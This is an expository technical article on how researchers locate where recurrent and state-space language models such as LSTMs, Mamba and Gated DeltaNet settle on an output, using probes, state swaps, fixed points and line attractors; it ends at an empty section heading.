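# Locating where recurrent and state-space language models commit to an output through hidden-state dynamics

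## What does it mean for a recurrent language model to commit to an output?

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. To generate text, a program picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A recurrent language model stores what it retains of the text in a recurrent state, a vector or matrix of fixed size. After each token, it replaces this state with a new one computed from the old state and the token. Transformers, the more common design, keep a separate entry for every earlier token, and their attention layers search those entries whenever a new token arrives. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) describes the difference in terms of compression. Attention does not compress the text, so its memory grows as the text gets longer, while a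 recurrent model uses a constant amount of computation per token but has access only to what its state retains.

In a purely recurrent model, the beginning of a text can affect the end only through the state. When such a model reads a film review and has to finish with "positive" or "negative", its states after each word form a trajectory, and the verdict settles somewhere along it. Researchers want to know at which word, in which layer and along which directions of the state this happens. The answer depends a good deal on how they define "settles", and also on how the model updates its state.

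### How the state changes from one token to the next

Every recurrent model has the form

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the vector that stands for token $t$, $h_t$ is the state after that token, and $F$ is a function whose weights stay fixed once training ends. In the simplest case the prediction comes straight off the state. The model multiplies $h_t$ by a matrix, adds a vector, and applies the softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, used this notation for a tool that plots single entries of the state against the words of a text, and they called the change in the state over time "hidden state dynamics".

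In a plain recurrent neural network (RNN) the update is

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$$

The matrix $W$ mixes the entries of the old state, $U$ adds the new token, and the tanh keeps every entry between −1 and 1. If the network receives the same token repeatedly, its state may converge to a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged.

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries two vectors, a cell state $c_t$ and a hidden state $h_t$. In outline,

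$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

with $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ hold numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$, and $g_t$ is the candidate for new content. An entry of the cell state whose forget gate $f_t$ is near 1 and whose input gate $i_t$ is near 0 passes through a token almost untouched. With the forget gate near 0 it vanishes in one step. Anyone looking for a decision in an LSTM therefore has two vectors to search. Strobelt and colleagues' tool can display either, and they found the cell states easier to work with.

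State-space layers start from a differential equation, $h'(t) = A h(t) + B x(t)$, and turn it into a step-by-step rule. In Gu and Dao's Mamba the rule is

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t, \qquad \bar{A}_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$$

The matrix $A$ is diagonal and the same for all tokens. The layer computes the step size $\Delta_t$, the writing vector behind $\bar{B}_t$ and the reading vector $C_t$ from each token, which is what makes Mamba a selective state-space model. Earlier state-space models used the same values at every position, so they could not skip a filler word or keep a name based on the token itself. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the step size as a single control over both forgetting and writing: a large $\Delta_t$ shrinks the old state and gives the current token more weight, and a small one leaves the state nearly unchanged.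 For a state entry with $A = -1$, about 5% of the old value survives one token at $\Delta_t = 3$, and about 90% survives at $\Delta_t = 0.1$. Even at $\Delta_t = 0.1$, only 0.7% is left after 50 tokens. To carry an early choice through a long text, the layer therefore has to keep the step size very close to zero on the irrelevant tokens in between.

Other layers keep a matrix $S_t$ and use it as an associative memory. Each token supplies a key vector $k_t$ and a value vector $v_t$, and a later token retrieves what the matrix holds by multiplying it with a query vector, $o_t = S_t q_t$. Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, has this form too. It multiplies the whole matrix by one number $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 and adds $v_t k_t^\top$. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, objected that such a layer cannot forget one association without forgetting all of them equally.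 Their Gated DeltaNet adds the delta rule, which overwrites the value under a particular key:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

The writing strength $\beta_t$ lies between 0 and 1. If $k_t$ has length 1, multiplying both sides by it gives $S_t k_t = \alpha_t(1-\beta_t)S_{t-1}k_t + \beta_t v_t$. The layer therefore blends the old value under the current key with the new one, and at $\beta_t = 1$ only the new one remains. For any key orthogonal to $k_t$, the update only multiplies the stored value by $\alpha_t$. An answer in such a memory can thus last for thousands of tokens and then disappear at a single token that uses its key.

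These differences affect how well a model retrieves a pass-key hidden in a longer text. Yang and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters and found that Mamba-2's accuracy fell from 99.2% at about 1,000 tokens to 30.4% at about 8,000, while Gated DeltaNet still scored 91.8% at the longer length. DeltaNet, which has the delta rule but no overall decay, scored higher still, at 98.8%. But when the test was to find a number hidden in a haystack of text, DeltaNet scored only 18.6% at about 4,000 tokens, compared with 92.2% for Gated DeltaNet. Yang and colleagues attribute DeltaNet's low score to its lack of a quick way to clear out old material.

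Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, introduced a relative of this design. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, give its core update, leaving out normalisation and output gates. With rows and columns arranged as above it reads

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\left[D_t - \hat{k}_t (b_t \odot \hat{k}_t)^\top\right] + v_t k_t^\top$$

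Here $D_t$ is a diagonal matrix, so each channel decays at its own rate. The removal key $\hat{k}_t$ can differ from the write key $k_t$, so RWKV-7 can erase content stored under one key and write under another within a single token.

Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7 have affine recurrences, unlike the RNN and the LSTM. For given inputs, the next state is a matrix times the current state plus a vector (once a matrix state is unrolled into a long vector). One can therefore compute exactly what each earlier step contributes to the current state. A whole Mamba model is far from affine, though, because the input to the second layer depends on the state of the first.

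### Which current models use such layers

Mamba and RWKV-7 are fully recurrent and have no attention layers. The largest recurrent models mix recurrent and attention layers. Tan and colleagues compared eleven high-performing models with public weights as of 22 September 2026, and five of them contain recurrent layers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has three Kimi Delta Attention layers for every attention layer. Kimi Delta Attention is recurrent, a variant of Gated DeltaNet with a separate decay for each channel. Alibaba's three Qwen3.8 models in the comparison use Gated DeltaNet in the same proportion. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash has 34 Kimi Delta Attention layers and 11 sparse attention layers, which attend to a selection of earlier tokens.

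All eleven keep some way to look up individual earlier tokens, so none relies on a recurrent state alone. This complicates the search for commitment in the models that people use. The attention layers of a hybrid store entries for earlier tokens, and an answer missing from the recurrent state may be there. Even a layer without attention can hold information outside its main state. Lahoti and colleagues note that Mamba and Gated DeltaNet apply short convolutions, which are weighted sums over the last few tokens, outside the core recurrence. Such a model must also keep those last few inputs when it generates text.

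### State, residual stream and logits

In a model with many layers, the recurrent state is one of three things that one could inspect. The residual stream is the vector at a single token position that each layer reads and adds to. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes it for a transformer as $x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + f^{\ell}(x^{\ell})$, with $\ell$ for the layer. For a recurrent model one only has to let the added term depend on the layer's own state as well. Writing $r$ for the residual stream,

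$$r_t^{\ell+1} = r_t^{\ell} + f^{\ell}(r_t^{\ell}, h_{t-1}^{\ell})$$

After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, one score per vocabulary token. The softmax turns these into probabilities. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) uses roughly the smallest model that has all these parts. Each token, 0 or 1, becomes a vector, passes through one Mamba layer and a small feed-forward network, and comes out as a logit.

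The recurrent state carries information from token to token within one layer, while the residual stream carries it from layer to layer at one token, and the two can hold quite different information. For example, a matrix state may store a name under a key that is orthogonal to the current query. Then $S_t q_t$ contains nothing of the name, so this layer adds no trace of it to the residual stream or the logits, although a query 50 tokens later may retrieve it. Reading the state will find such content, perhaps long before it affects the output, but reading the logits at every token will miss it.

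Commitment can be located by token, by layer or by loop iteration. Its position on the token axis is the number of tokens of text after which the output settles. Its position on the layer axis is the layer at which the prediction for a given token takes its final form. The loop axis exists only in models that pass the residual stream through the same block of layers several times before producing a token, and position on it is the number of iterations after which the answer stops changing. Farid separates depth, training and generation as three "clocks", and loop iteration is a fourth. "The answer settles at layer 20" and "the answer settles at token 300" describe different trajectories, so both can be true of the same run.

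The layer and token axes also suit different mathematics. Farid points out that a forward pass covers between 6 and about 100 layers, which is too few for concepts that describe long-run behaviour, such as an attractor (a state or set of states to which nearby trajectories converge). A text can run to many thousands of tokens, which is long enough, but the input changes at every step.

### Two meanings of commitment

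Read-out commitment is the first point $t$ from which a decoder $D$, applied to the hidden state, keeps giving the model's final output $y$, so that $D(h_s) = y$ for every $s$ from $t$ to the end. It depends on the choice of decoder and describes only the run that took place. Irreversible commitment is the first point after which no permitted later input can change the output. It therefore depends on which inputs are permitted, and it also covers how the model would respond to inputs it did not receive.

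Read-out commitment can come before irreversible commitment, as a parity task shows. The model reads a sequence of bits and outputs whether the number of ones is odd. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, a decoder that reads the running count gives odd, odd, even, odd, odd, odd, so read-out commitment comes at the fourth bit. Irreversible commitment comes only at the sixth, because a final 1 would have reversed the result. The set of permitted continuations is harder to choose for a language model. If any text may follow, it could include an instruction to give the opposite answer, so almost no commitment is irreversible before the model gives its answer. A useful claim about irreversible commitment therefore has to specify a narrower set, such as all continuations that end the review within ten words.

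Researchers usually read a hidden state with a probe, a small and often linear classifier trained to predict some variable from such states. To find read-out commitment, they collect states from many texts, label each with the output the model eventually gave, train a probe, and apply it token by token to held-out texts. High accuracy at token 40 means that a classifier of that kind can recover the output from the state at token 40, but it does not show whether the rest of the computation uses that information.

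A state swap, also called patching or an interchange intervention, tests whether the model uses the information in its state. The researcher runs the model on two texts that lead to different outputs, copies the state from the first run into the second at a chosen token, and lets the second run continue with its own remaining tokens. If the second run now produces the first text's output, the state at that token carried the information that made the outputs differ. The researcher can swap the whole state, one layer's part of it, or only its component along a few directions. In a hybrid model, which also has attention layers, the researcher must also decide whether to copy the stored attention entries.

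### A worked example

The smallest example has a single number for a state:

$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad h_0 = 0$$

At each step, the hidden state keeps 90% of its old value and adds the input, which can be any number between −1 and 1. In this example, the inputs are 1, 1, 1, −0.5, −0.5, and the output is the sign of $h_5$.

| Step | Input | State | $h_5$ if all later inputs are −1 | $h_5$ if $h_t$ becomes $-h_t$ |
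|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −2.783 | −0.067 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.9 | −1.325 | −1.525 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.71 | 0.295 | −3.145 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 1.939 | 0.745 | −2.245 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 1.245 | 1.245 | −1.245 |

The final output is positive, and the state is positive from step 1 on, so read-out commitment occurs at step 1 when the sign is the decoder. The output can still change at that point, since four inputs of −1 would bring the final state down to −2.783. A reversal is still possible after step 2 but not after step 3, because two more steps shrink the state of 2.71 to 0.81 × 2.71 = 2.195, and two inputs can subtract at most 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. Irreversible commitment therefore occurs at step 3, two steps after the decoder first gave the right answer.

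With $m$ inputs still to come, the output is irreversible once the state exceeds $10(0.9^{-m} - 1)$ in size. That threshold is 1.11 for one remaining input, 2.35 for two and 10.9 for seven. But the state can never reach 10, however many inputs of 1 come in a row. The decay rate alone therefore prevents any output in this system from becoming irreversible more than six inputs before the end, no matter how long or one-sided the text is.

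The last column of the table shows the effect of a state swap, which replaces $h_t$ with $-h_t$, the state that the mirror-image inputs would have produced. The swap flips the output at all five steps, though only barely at step 1. This shows that the state carries the choice throughout, but it does not identify step 3 as the point of irreversible commitment. The size of the effect does not identify that point either, although it peaks at step 3 with these inputs. If all five inputs were 1, irreversible commitment would still come at step 3, but the effect of the swap would keep growing until step 5.

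### Scoring a finite set of answers

In the example the decoder was obvious. For a language model that writes several lines before it answers, someone has to choose one, and a trained probe brings its own errors with it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid the probe by using the model's own probabilities. They fix a small set of allowed answers and, for each answer, the wordings that count as giving it. At every token of the response they stop and compute how probable the model makes each wording as the next stretch of text. The score $S$ of an answer is the logarithm of the summed probabilities of its wordings. With two answers everything comes down to one number,

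$$\delta_t = S_t(\text{yes}) - S_t(\text{no})$$

and the share of probability that goes to "yes" is $1/(1+e^{-\delta_t})$.

Answer onset is the first token at which a simple text-matching parser can extract the answer from the response. The commitment time is the earliest token before onset at which the eventual answer ranks first by a margin of at least $\gamma$ and then stays first until onset. The lead is the number of tokens between commitment and onset. Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma = 2$, which corresponds to about 88% of the probability. This is read-out commitment on the token axis, with the model's own continuation probabilities as the decoder.

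The definition was tested on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a transformer. The main task gave the model four numbers and asked whether their sum was even. The answer had a fixed form of five lines: two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and a verdict of yes or no. Variants changed the prompt wording or the answer words, or asked the model to compare two sums.

| Condition | Runs | Mean onset (token) | Mean lead, $\gamma = 2$ | Mean lead, $\gamma = 8$ |
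|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 96 | 43.1 | 17.4 | 13.7 |
| Changed prompt | 96 | 53.8 | 19.7 | 15.3 |
| Changed answer words | 96 | 41.3 | 17.2 | 16.2 |
| Comparison of sums | 64 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 20.8 |

The score tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct. In the comparison task, the model got 84% of the sums right, but in every run it gave the answer that was ahead just before onset. Eight of the wrong runs also met the criterion, with a mean lead of 18.6 tokens.

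Some of the lead comes from the response format. The parser marks the official onset at the verdict line, but the line above already contains "even" or "odd", so the answer is readable several tokens earlier. The mean also overstates the typical lead, since the median in the parity condition was 10 tokens. In that condition, $\delta_t$ changed sign more than four times per run on average, which is why the definition requires the lead to last. A stricter replication, in which the parser could read every response, also gave positive but shorter leads.

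Zhang and colleagues also explain why one test for early commitment fails. The test stops the model partway, lets it finish by always taking the likeliest token, and treats a matching answer as evidence that the model had already committed. If the original run also took the likeliest token throughout, the restart can only reproduce it, so the answer will match even from the first token. In that case the test allows only one continuation, so it counts every output as irreversible from the start.

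The definition also applies to models without attention, since it uses only the probabilities that a model gives to continuations. The procedure would take little compute on a purely recurrent model, because the state at token $t$ can be saved, used to score each wording, and then restored before generation continues. But Zhang and colleagues ran their replications on Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B, which are also transformers, so the leads they found provide little evidence about how early a Mamba or Gated DeltaNet model would settle.

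They also did not show that the preference they measured controls the answer. When they pushed the residual stream along a direction that predicts $\delta$, the strongest push moved the score in the intended direction in 68% of the states, by 0.115 on average, compared with a typical margin of about 2.58. The leading answer changed in 1.6% of cases, and no final answer changed in a small test of full generation. They left the most direct test of commitment for later work, which is to swap states before and after the commitment time and compare how often the answer follows the swapped state.

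## How do fixed points show where a recurrent text classifier decides?

A recurrent text classifier reads a whole text and computes a single label from its last state, $h_T$. The readout works as in a simple recurrent language model, but it gives one score per class instead of one per token, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Each row of the readout matrix is the readout vector of a class, so a state that points in the direction of the "sports" vector gets a high score for "sports". These classifiers are much smaller than current language models, so researchers can map the region of state space that their trajectories pass through and look for where the label changes.

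The standard method for mapping a recurrent network's fixed points comes from Sussillo and Barak's *Opening the Black Box* (2012). They explored the hypothesis that a network's fixed points, both stable and unstable, and its nearly linear behaviour around them can reveal how it carries out its task.

### Finding the points and reading their eigenvalues

The researcher begins by holding the input constant, so that the update $F(h, x)$ depends on the state alone. For text the usual choice is $x = 0$, an input vector that stands for no word at all. The next step is a search for exact or approximate fixed points. The quantity to minimise is the speed

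$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h, x) - h \rVert^2$$

which is zero at a fixed point and small at a "slow point", where the state barely moves. An optimiser starts from a state that the network visited while reading real text and adjusts this state, leaving the weights alone, until $q$ stops falling. Different starting states lead to different minima, so the search needs hundreds or thousands of starts.

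Around each minimum $h^*$ the researcher then replaces the network with a linear approximation. With $\Delta h_t$ for the displacement of the state from $h^*$,

$$\Delta h_t \approx J_{\text{rec}}\, \Delta h_{t-1} + J_{\text{inp}}\, x_t$$

Here $J_{\text{rec}}$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one, and $J_{\text{inp}}$ holds the derivatives with respect to the input. Each fixed point has its own pair of matrices.

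The eigenvalues of $J_{\text{rec}}$ give the last piece. A displacement along an eigenvector keeps its direction, and each step multiplies it by the eigenvalue $\lambda$ (a complex eigenvalue also rotates it). An eigenvector together with its eigenvalue is called a mode. After $k$ tokens a share $|\lambda|^k$ of the displacement remains. Writing this share as $e^{-k/\tau}$ gives a memory length in tokens,

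$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}$$

for any eigenvalue smaller than 1 in size. After $\tau$ tokens, about 37% of the displacement is left.

| Size of eigenvalue | Memory length $\tau$ (tokens) | Share left after 10 tokens | Share left after 175 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 35% | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 90% | 17% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 99% | 84% |

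If every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1, small displacements fade and the fixed point is stable. If an eigenvalue has magnitude above 1, small displacements along its direction grow. A fixed point with some growing and some fading directions is a saddle.

In the linear approximation, the words of a text act independently of each other and their effects add up. A word $x_t$ that comes $k$ tokens before the end contributes

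$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k \; r_a \left(\ell_a^\top J_{\text{inp}}\, x_t\right)$$

to the final state. The left eigenvector $\ell_a$ determines how strongly the word excites mode $a$, the right eigenvector $r_a$ is the direction in which the effect lies, and $\lambda_a^k$ is the share that survives to the end. If the approximation holds, this formula gives the influence of every word on the label.

### Sentiment as a position on a line

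Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied the method to networks that label a review as positive or negative. They trained plain RNNs, LSTMs, gated recurrent units (GRUs) and update-gate RNNs. A GRU uses gates to blend its single state vector with a candidate for the new one, and an update-gate RNN does the same with one gate. They trained each architecture on three datasets: 50,000 IMDB film reviews, 500,000 Yelp reviews, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

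Maheswaranathan and colleagues' main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. They collected its states on 1,000 test reviews and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the states varied most. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance, whereas the states of an untrained LSTM on the same reviews spread over many more. The search for fixed points found about 500 states in which a typical entry changes by less than 0.0001 per token. These states lay along a curve that ran in the direction of the readout vector. To check that the network stays close to this curve, they started the LSTM from randomly chosen states it had visited and gave it no input. Its state stopped moving within a few steps.

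The eigenvalues explain why the curve can store a verdict. At each fixed point, nearly all modes fade quickly. The slowest has a memory length of roughly 1,000 tokens, and the next two about 100. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the table above, a push along the slowest mode at the start of such a review keeps about 84% of its strength to the end. Because this mode points along the curve, the state keeps its position along the curve and loses almost everything else, which makes the curve an approximate line attractor.

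Maheswaranathan and colleagues took 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words and computed $\ell_1^\top J_{\text{inp}}\, x$, which measures how much each word pushes the state along the slowest mode. Positive and negative words pushed it in opposite directions, and neutral words barely moved it. The pattern held at fixed points all along the line, so "great" moves the state towards the positive end whether the review so far has been positive or negative. The other architectures and datasets gave similar results, except for a plain RNN on Yelp that developed an unstable oscillation.

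The linear approximation reproduces a single step of the LSTM well, with an error of about 10% in the next state. Over many steps the errors build up and the two trajectories diverge, and the linearised LSTM classifies reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so linearity alone does not explain the failure. The analysis describes the effect of one word at one moment but cannot predict the label of a whole review.

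A network that only moved along this line would be counting positive and negative words. A bag-of-words classifier does this by adding up one fixed weight per word, ignoring word order. It reached 93.4% accuracy on Yelp, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM and 95.8% for the GRU. On IMDB it reached 88.5% and beat all four recurrent networks. So counting accounts for most of these classifiers' accuracy, leaving about two percentage points unexplained on Yelp.

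### Words that change the words after them

The recurrent network is more accurate than a bag-of-words model because it uses word order. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of the test reviews, and the network's accuracy fell by about 4%, to near the bag-of-words level. Shuffling breaks up phrases such as "not bad", in which one word changes the effect of another.

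They first studied modifiers in an invented language. Ordinary words had values between −2 and 2. One modifier, like "extremely", doubled the value of the next word, and another, like "not", reversed the sign of the next four. They trained a GRU to output the running total over 50 random words. It developed a line attractor, and ordinary words moved the state along it. The modifiers pushed the state off the line for as long as they applied, which was one token after "extremely" and four after "not". Erasing the part of the state along one or two fast modes eliminated the modifiers' effect.

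Nobody knew in advance which words act this way for the GRU trained on Yelp, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fed it each of the 10,000 most common words and measured how much each one changed the input Jacobian, that is, how differently the network would respond to the next word. The words with large changes included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "zero" and "five", which matter before "stars". After "not" or "extremely", the state drifted back to the line over 5 to 10 tokens. Two directions, with mean memory lengths of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens, captured 96.2% of the variance among the displacements.

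Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then removed these directions from the state at every token. The network could no longer handle modifiers but still added up the positive and negative words, both in single examples and across the test set. So the network does use these directions for context, which the eigenvalues alone could not establish. The researchers also added these context effects to the bag-of-words model, using extra weights that switch on after a modifier, or near the beginning or end of a review, and then fade. Its accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU, which scored 95.84%.

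The first and last words of a review affected the classification more than those in between. Training had placed the GRU's initial state off the line, where it responds to words as it would after "extremely". Removing this displacement reduced the number of correctly classified test reviews by 68, while removing two random directions did not reduce it. The last words have more effect because a word such as "awful" at first moves the score further than it does in the long run. This excess takes around 50 tokens to fade, and the review ends before it can. Adding 50 empty tokens to every review, so that the excess could fade, reduced the number of correctly classified test reviews by 20.

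Both findings complicate a search for the point of commitment. If a researcher applies the network's readout after every token and looks for the last change of sign, commitment may appear to come later than the last piece of evidence that mattered. This can happen when a strong word in the middle of a review temporarily flips the score, which then flips back without new evidence as the word's excess effect fades. Position on the line also does not determine how the next word will change the score. From the same position, "bad" lowers the score after "the" and raises it after "not". A decoder that uses only the position on the line misses this effect of a modifier for up to ten tokens after it.

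### More than two classes

Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, studied what replaces the line when there are more labels. They also began with an invented language, which had one evidence word per class and one neutral word. The correct label was the class with the most evidence words. In a GRU trained on three classes, more than 97% of the hidden-state variance lay in two dimensions, and the states filled an equilateral triangle, with the three readout vectors pointing to its corners. Each evidence word moved the state towards its class's corner by about the same amount wherever the state was, and the neutral word had almost no effect.

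The triangle is flat because the label depends only on relative scores. Adding 5 to all three class scores leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the network can discard the total and keep two differences. For $N$ classes, $N-1$ differences are enough, and the resulting shape is a simplex, which is a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. In networks trained on up to ten invented classes, more than 95% of the variance was in $N-1$ dimensions.

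Networks trained on real news items behaved similarly. Training on three categories of the AG News dataset, whose descriptions average 35 words, gave a somewhat lopsided triangle. The word "football" pushed the state far towards the "Sports" corner. The linearised LSTM had two modes with memories as long as a typical text, both in the plane of the triangle. Training on all four categories gave a tetrahedron in GRUs and LSTMs, but a square in update-gate RNNs.

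The hidden states form different shapes for other kinds of label. For Yelp ratings from one to five stars, they spread over a plane rather than along a line from bad to good. One direction corresponds roughly to sentiment and the other to intensity, so "okay" counts as evidence for three stars, and "horrible" has a different effect from several uses of "poor". When a text can carry two independent labels, such as "admiration" and "approval", the network has to track the evidence for each separately, and the states fill a square.

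Aitken and colleagues could predict many of these shapes from word counts. They tabulated how often each word occurs in each class and decomposed the table into independent patterns. The number of patterns needed to explain most of the table matched the number of dimensions in the network. Training also affected the shape. A stronger penalty on large weights flattened the tetrahedron into a square, and in 26 of 30 runs "Sports" ended up opposite "Business", the two classes whose evidence words conflict most. In the star-rating networks, stronger penalties shrank the plane to a line and then to a point. No mode then had a memory as long as a review, yet the networks did better than chance, and Aitken and colleagues could not explain how. A classifier can apparently carry some evidence to the end that this analysis does not detect.

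### Adding up evidence

On a line or a simplex, a decision works like a vote count. In the invented language of Aitken and colleagues, each new word can reduce the leading class's lead over a rival by at most one, so with $m$ words left, the label is irreversible once the lead exceeds $m$. In a phrase of 20 words, a class that leads by 6 after word 15 has won, while a class that leads by 4 can still lose. That class may have led since the second word, in which case read-out commitment came at least 13 words before irreversible commitment.

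In such a system, the same state can be final in a short text and open in a long one, because whether the label can still change depends on how many words are left. The eigenvalue of the slow mode only sets an upper limit on how early a label can become irreversible. In the one-number example of the previous section, that limit was 6 inputs before the end. If the state kept 99.9% of its value per step instead of 90%, the limit would be 692 inputs. A sentiment network with a memory of 1,000 tokens could in principle settle on a label for a long, one-sided review hundreds of words before the end, but the label for a balanced review would stay open until the last word.

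### Separate stable points

A network could also decide by falling into one of several separate stable points. The simplest example is again a single number,

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

Without input, the classifier's hidden state has three fixed points, at about −0.96, 0 and 0.96. The middle one is unstable, with an eigenvalue of 2, so even weak evidence pushes the state towards one of the outer two. Those are stable, with an eigenvalue of 0.17. If every input lies between −0.5 and 0.5, a state that exceeds 0.585 can never fall below zero again. This threshold marks irreversible commitment, and it does not depend on how much text remains.

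The threshold applies to the strength of the inputs, not their number. If inputs of −0.6 are allowed, twelve in a row reverse the sign even when the state starts at 0.96. In a system that adds up evidence, by contrast, enough weak words can always outweigh a few strong ones.

This example also shows how the formula for memory length can mislead. It gives $\tau = 0.56$ tokens at the stable points, yet once the state settles near one of the two points, it can stay there forever. The formula measures how long a small displacement around one point lasts, not how long the state stays near that point.

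In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) found separate stable points in networks trained to detect intent, meaning what a user wants from a short request, such as playing music or rating a book. They trained very small networks on SNIPS, a dataset of about 14,500 requests with seven intents. They searched for fixed points starting from more than 25,000 states the networks had visited, and classified the points they found by the number of directions in which small disturbances grow.

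| Network | State size | Stable points | Saddles with one growing direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RNN | 10 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Plain RNN | 16 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU | 16 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The basin of a stable point is the set of states from which a network without input ends up at that point, and saddles typically lie on the borders between basins. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, had already called this arrangement unexpected, since earlier work on text classification had found continuous lines and simplexes. The states also took up fewer dimensions than the six that the rule of Aitken and colleagues predicts for seven classes. GRUs and plain RNNs with 20 state entries needed four, and LSTMs needed five.

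Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues suggest that the stable points can be interpreted as centres of the regions for the different intents. But each intent cannot have its own stable point, because they found only three to five stable points for seven intents. If such a network ran on without input, some requests with different intents would end up at the same point. The network must therefore separate these requests and give its answer before its state comes to rest.

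The final states separate well. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues grouped them into seven clusters and computed the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and they treat 0.5 as the threshold for good clusters. States from all positions in the sentence scored about 0.5, and final states scored between 0.72 and 0.81. The researchers chose the number of clusters, but they found that the clusters match the readout. The cosine similarity between a cluster's centre and its readout vector averaged 0.93 to 0.96, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction.

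A second dataset, ATIS, showed that a separate cluster does not guarantee the matching label. It contains requests for flight information, 74% of which have the same intent. A GRU reached 93.7% accuracy on it but did badly on rare intents. Requests for a flight number formed a fairly distinct cluster, with a silhouette score of 0.56, but the readout vector was not closely aligned with it (similarity 0.57), and the network labelled only two of eight correctly. Requests about aircraft were mixed up with other intents, with a silhouette score of −0.13, but the readout vector pointed at their centre and the network labelled six of nine correctly. These counts are very small, but they illustrate why a researcher who sees a state enter a cluster has to check the readout before calling it a decision.

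Separate stable points are also hard to distinguish from a continuous attractor by numerical search. Aitken and colleagues mapped the speed of the hidden state across the triangle of a news classifier. The state moved slowly everywhere in the triangle relative to the length of a text, and even more slowly in small areas near the corners. Their experiments could not determine whether any of these states was an exact fixed point. The distinction makes little difference over 35 words. But if the corners are stable and the rest of the triangle is only slow, the state would drift into a corner over many thousands of neutral words. The network would then lose the exact balance of evidence but keep the leading class. Whether such a network adds up evidence or crosses a threshold would therefore depend on the length of the text.

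### The objection from changing input

All these charts describe a network that receives the same input at every step, usually zero. In real text, the input changes with each word, and in a network with gates, each word can also change how much of the old state the network keeps. A fixed point computed at zero input may therefore have little to do with how the network behaves in the middle of a sentence.

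Maheswaranathan and colleagues argue that a zero input is a fair stand-in for an uninformative word, because the average of all word vectors lay within 0.008 of zero and linearising around this average gave the same results. The state also hardly moved when they cut off the input, which suggests that it stays near the fixed points during real reviews. On this view, each word in a text gives a small push to a system that is otherwise close to rest. Aitken and colleagues support this view with their finding that a given word pushes the state in nearly the same way everywhere in the triangle.

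Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues divide the work into three steps: finding the fixed points under constant input, linearising around them, and examining how changing inputs deflect the state. This plan meets the objection, but they did little beyond the first step for the fixed points of their own networks. They classified each point as stable or as a saddle but did not trace how actual words move the state from one basin to another.

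In their study of modifiers, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo dropped the assumption that the state is near a fixed point. They linearised with respect to the input alone, around the network's state just after a modifier. In the invented language, this linearisation reproduced the next word's effect on the readout to about 92%.

These replies are convincing for tasks in which most words have little effect and the effects of the rest add up. They are weaker where a single token can overwrite the state. The network processes individual words, not their average, so even if the average word vector is close to zero, eigenvalues at zero input cannot show that a particular word closes a forget gate. The Hartman–Grobman theorem, the usual justification for linearisation, guarantees that a system behaves like its linear approximation near a fixed point only if no eigenvalue has size exactly 1. A perfect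 line attractor has an eigenvalue of size 1, so the theorem does not apply, and the case for the approximation there rests on the measured error of 10% per step.

One way to avoid the problem is to estimate the dynamics from real trajectories with the input included. State-space models still need a different method, because an affine recurrence under constant input cannot have more than one isolated fixed point.

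## Where does an LSTM language model fix the form of a coming word?

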